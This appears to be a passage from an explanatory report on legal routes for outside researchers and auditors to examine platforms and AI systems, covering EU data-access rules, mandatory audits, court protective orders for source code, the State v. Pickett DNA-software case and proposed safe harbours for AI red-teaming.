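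3. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to children or elections, or platforms' measures against those risks.
4. If the application meets the conditions, the coordinator sends the platform a formal request that specifies how it must provide the data. For sensitive data, this may be a secure environment that the researcher can work in but not copy from.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes.

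A platform can ask for changes to a request if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. But it has to propose another way to meet the request, such as providing less detailed data or giving access in a more secure setting. The law's introductory text adds that commercial interests should not be a reason to refuse data that the research needs.

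The detailed rules for this route took effect only in October 2025. The same month, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to access data that is already public, which is a separate and simpler form of access. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

With data access, a researcher receives records of what a system did but cannot choose new inputs, as they could with black-box access. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video platform steers teenagers towards content about extreme dieting. The platform's records can show how many teenagers saw such videos and how often the platform recommended them, but not directly what an account would have seen if only the user's age had been different.

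The researcher could learn that by creating pairs of test accounts, as in a paired-input test. Test accounts cannot show how many real teenagers saw the videos, so a thorough study needs both the platform's data and test accounts. However, Article 40 gives researchers a right only to the data, and a platform's terms may prohibit fake accounts.

### Mandatory audits

Some laws require developers to commission an outside examination. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028.

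The value of a legal duty to hire an auditor depends on what the auditor can see. An auditor who reads a developer's safety policy and interviews staff can check whether the company followed its own procedures. To find out whether a model's safeguards work, the auditor also has to test the model or examine detailed results from someone else's tests.

The Digital Services Act sets rules for both access and confidentiality. Platforms must give their auditors all relevant data, admit them to their premises and answer their questions. The auditors must keep what they learn confidential, and their fee cannot depend on the result. The platform can remove confidential information from the public report, but it must send regulators the full version with reasons for each removal. Under the same terms, a frontier AI developer could remove a working jailbreak from the public report but would still have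 to disclose it to regulators.

### How courts protect secrets

In US civil cases, a party cannot deny the other side's expert access to material just because it is a trade secret. The judge can issue a protective order, which limits who sees the material and what they may do with it. Anyone who violates the order risks punishment by the court and a claim for damages.

The federal court for Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for patent cases involving highly sensitive material. Its main terms for source code are:

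- The expert reads the code on a secured computer without internet access, in a locked room.
- The expert cannot copy the code to another device, and can request paper copies only of limited portions needed for the case.
- The party that owns the code may watch the expert to prevent unauthorised copying, but may not spy on the expert's notes.
- The owner learns the expert's name beforehand and can object, in which case the judge can decide.

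Patent opponents are often direct competitors, so these terms have to protect secrets from people with a strong incentive to misuse them. The terms also slow the expert's work and leave the expert dependent on equipment that the other side controls. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times told a court that OpenAI engineers had erased data from a virtual machine on which the newspaper's experts were searching training data. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original file names and folders. The company blamed a configuration change that the newspaper had requested.

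### The Pickett case

This problem is harder in criminal courts, where a defendant may go to prison on the basis of a program's output. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of DNA from several people. Prosecutors had used it to link Corey Pickett to evidence in a murder case.

Programs of this kind report a likelihood ratio:

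LR = P(DNA data | the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data | an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of one million means the data would be a million times more probable if the suspect had contributed than if they had not. The chance of innocence also depends on all the other evidence, so it is not necessarily one in a million.

An expert can test such a program without seeing its code by mixing DNA from known people and checking the ratios the program gives. If its probabilities are right, someone whose DNA is not in the mixture should receive a ratio of one million or more at most once in a million times. By the rule of three, confirming this directly would take about three million tests without such a result. Simulated DNA profiles make that many tests possible, but they depend on assumptions about real mixtures. Laboratory tests are far fewer and may not include a mixture as degraded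 or complicated as the one in the case.

Reading the code can answer different questions.

| What the defence wants to know | Running the program | Reading the source code |
|---|---|---|
| How often it wrongly links people to known mixtures | Measures this directly | Gives only indirect evidence |
| Whether it discards data or applies an undocumented rule | Shows this only if a test triggers it | Can show this, if the reader finds the right passage |
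| Whether it follows its published method | Can expose some differences | Allows a line-by-line comparison |
| Whether the police used the same version | Can compare new results with the original ones, allowing for random variation | Requires proof that this code produced the version in use |

New York City's own DNA program illustrates the second row. After a federal judge gave the defence access to the program's code in 2016, an expert found that it sometimes dropped data from its calculations without making this clear to users. The city's laboratory defended the program's reliability.

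TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, had offered Pickett's experts a supervised inspection. They could take handwritten notes but would be liable for $1 million if they mishandled the material. The company also said TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. The defence wanted a usable copy that its experts could study with their own tools.

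The appeals court ordered disclosure of the code and related documents under a protective order, which it thought could protect the company without preventing a meaningful review. It told judges to consider whether expert testimony supports the request, how specific the request is, how well they can protect the company's property, and any other relevant facts.

Other courts have disagreed about the need for the code. In 2015, a California appeals court protected TrueAllele's code as a trade secret. In 2022, New York's highest court relied in part on studies of TrueAllele's accuracy when it upheld a conviction based on the program, although the defence had not received the code.

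### Whether testing is enough

The legal scholar Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that a machine's output can work like a witness's statement. A jury may have to trust the machine's conclusion without knowing about a design flaw, a mistaken assumption or an error in the input. Because a lawyer cannot cross-examine a program, Roth proposed other safeguards, including access before trial so that the opposing side can try different inputs and assumptions. This supports black-box access, with further disclosure when the outputs cannot settle the matter.

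The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets from criminal defendants. She reasoned that defendants are rarely business competitors and that a protective order can address the risk of a leak. A privilege would also encourage companies to exaggerate what is secret, and defendants would struggle to prove that evidence matters when they have not seen it.

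Cybergenetics replied that its code had taken long, expensive work to develop and that a leak would help competitors. It also argued that reliability should be tested through studies with known DNA samples, and that defence experts could run the program themselves without the code.

The argument about competitors is the weaker part of this reply, since courts routinely let competitors' experts read source code in patent cases. The argument about testing is stronger, because a program with untidy code can still give accurate answers, and reading 170,000 lines does not produce an error rate. But tests on ordinary mixtures are weak evidence of how the program handles an unusual one, which is when the defence has most reason to read the code. A court can order access to the source code as well as to the program for testing.

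An expert who has the source code of a language model or a neural-network hiring tool, but not its weights, could not reproduce its decision. Querying the exact version that made the decision, with the original inputs and settings, would be more useful than having the code alone.

### A safe harbour for uninvited testers

Most researchers have no court order, regulator's appointment or contract, and they risk losing their accounts. In 2023, for example, Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who had been testing whether its image generator reproduced scenes from films.

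In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed rules on matters such as privacy and reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts, since a suspension could stop a test even if the researcher were safe from a lawsuit. To provide this protection, companies could have independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance, or offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

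The legal risks in the United States come mainly from laws against unauthorised computer access and against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. NTIA noted that a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States*, may have narrowed the computer-access law but had not removed researchers' fears. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research.

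OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published standard terms that other companies can adopt to protect good-faith AI research. In October 2024 US copyright authorities declined to exempt AI safety testing from the law on bypassing technical protections, partly because they thought researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts.

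The EU's Code of Practice goes further than most company policies. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test models after release, provided the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or use their findings as a threat. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But the code is voluntary, and signatories set the criteria for free access. A researcher who does not qualify can still test the public product, but the code does not guarantee them a version without safeguards or access to the model's chain of thought.
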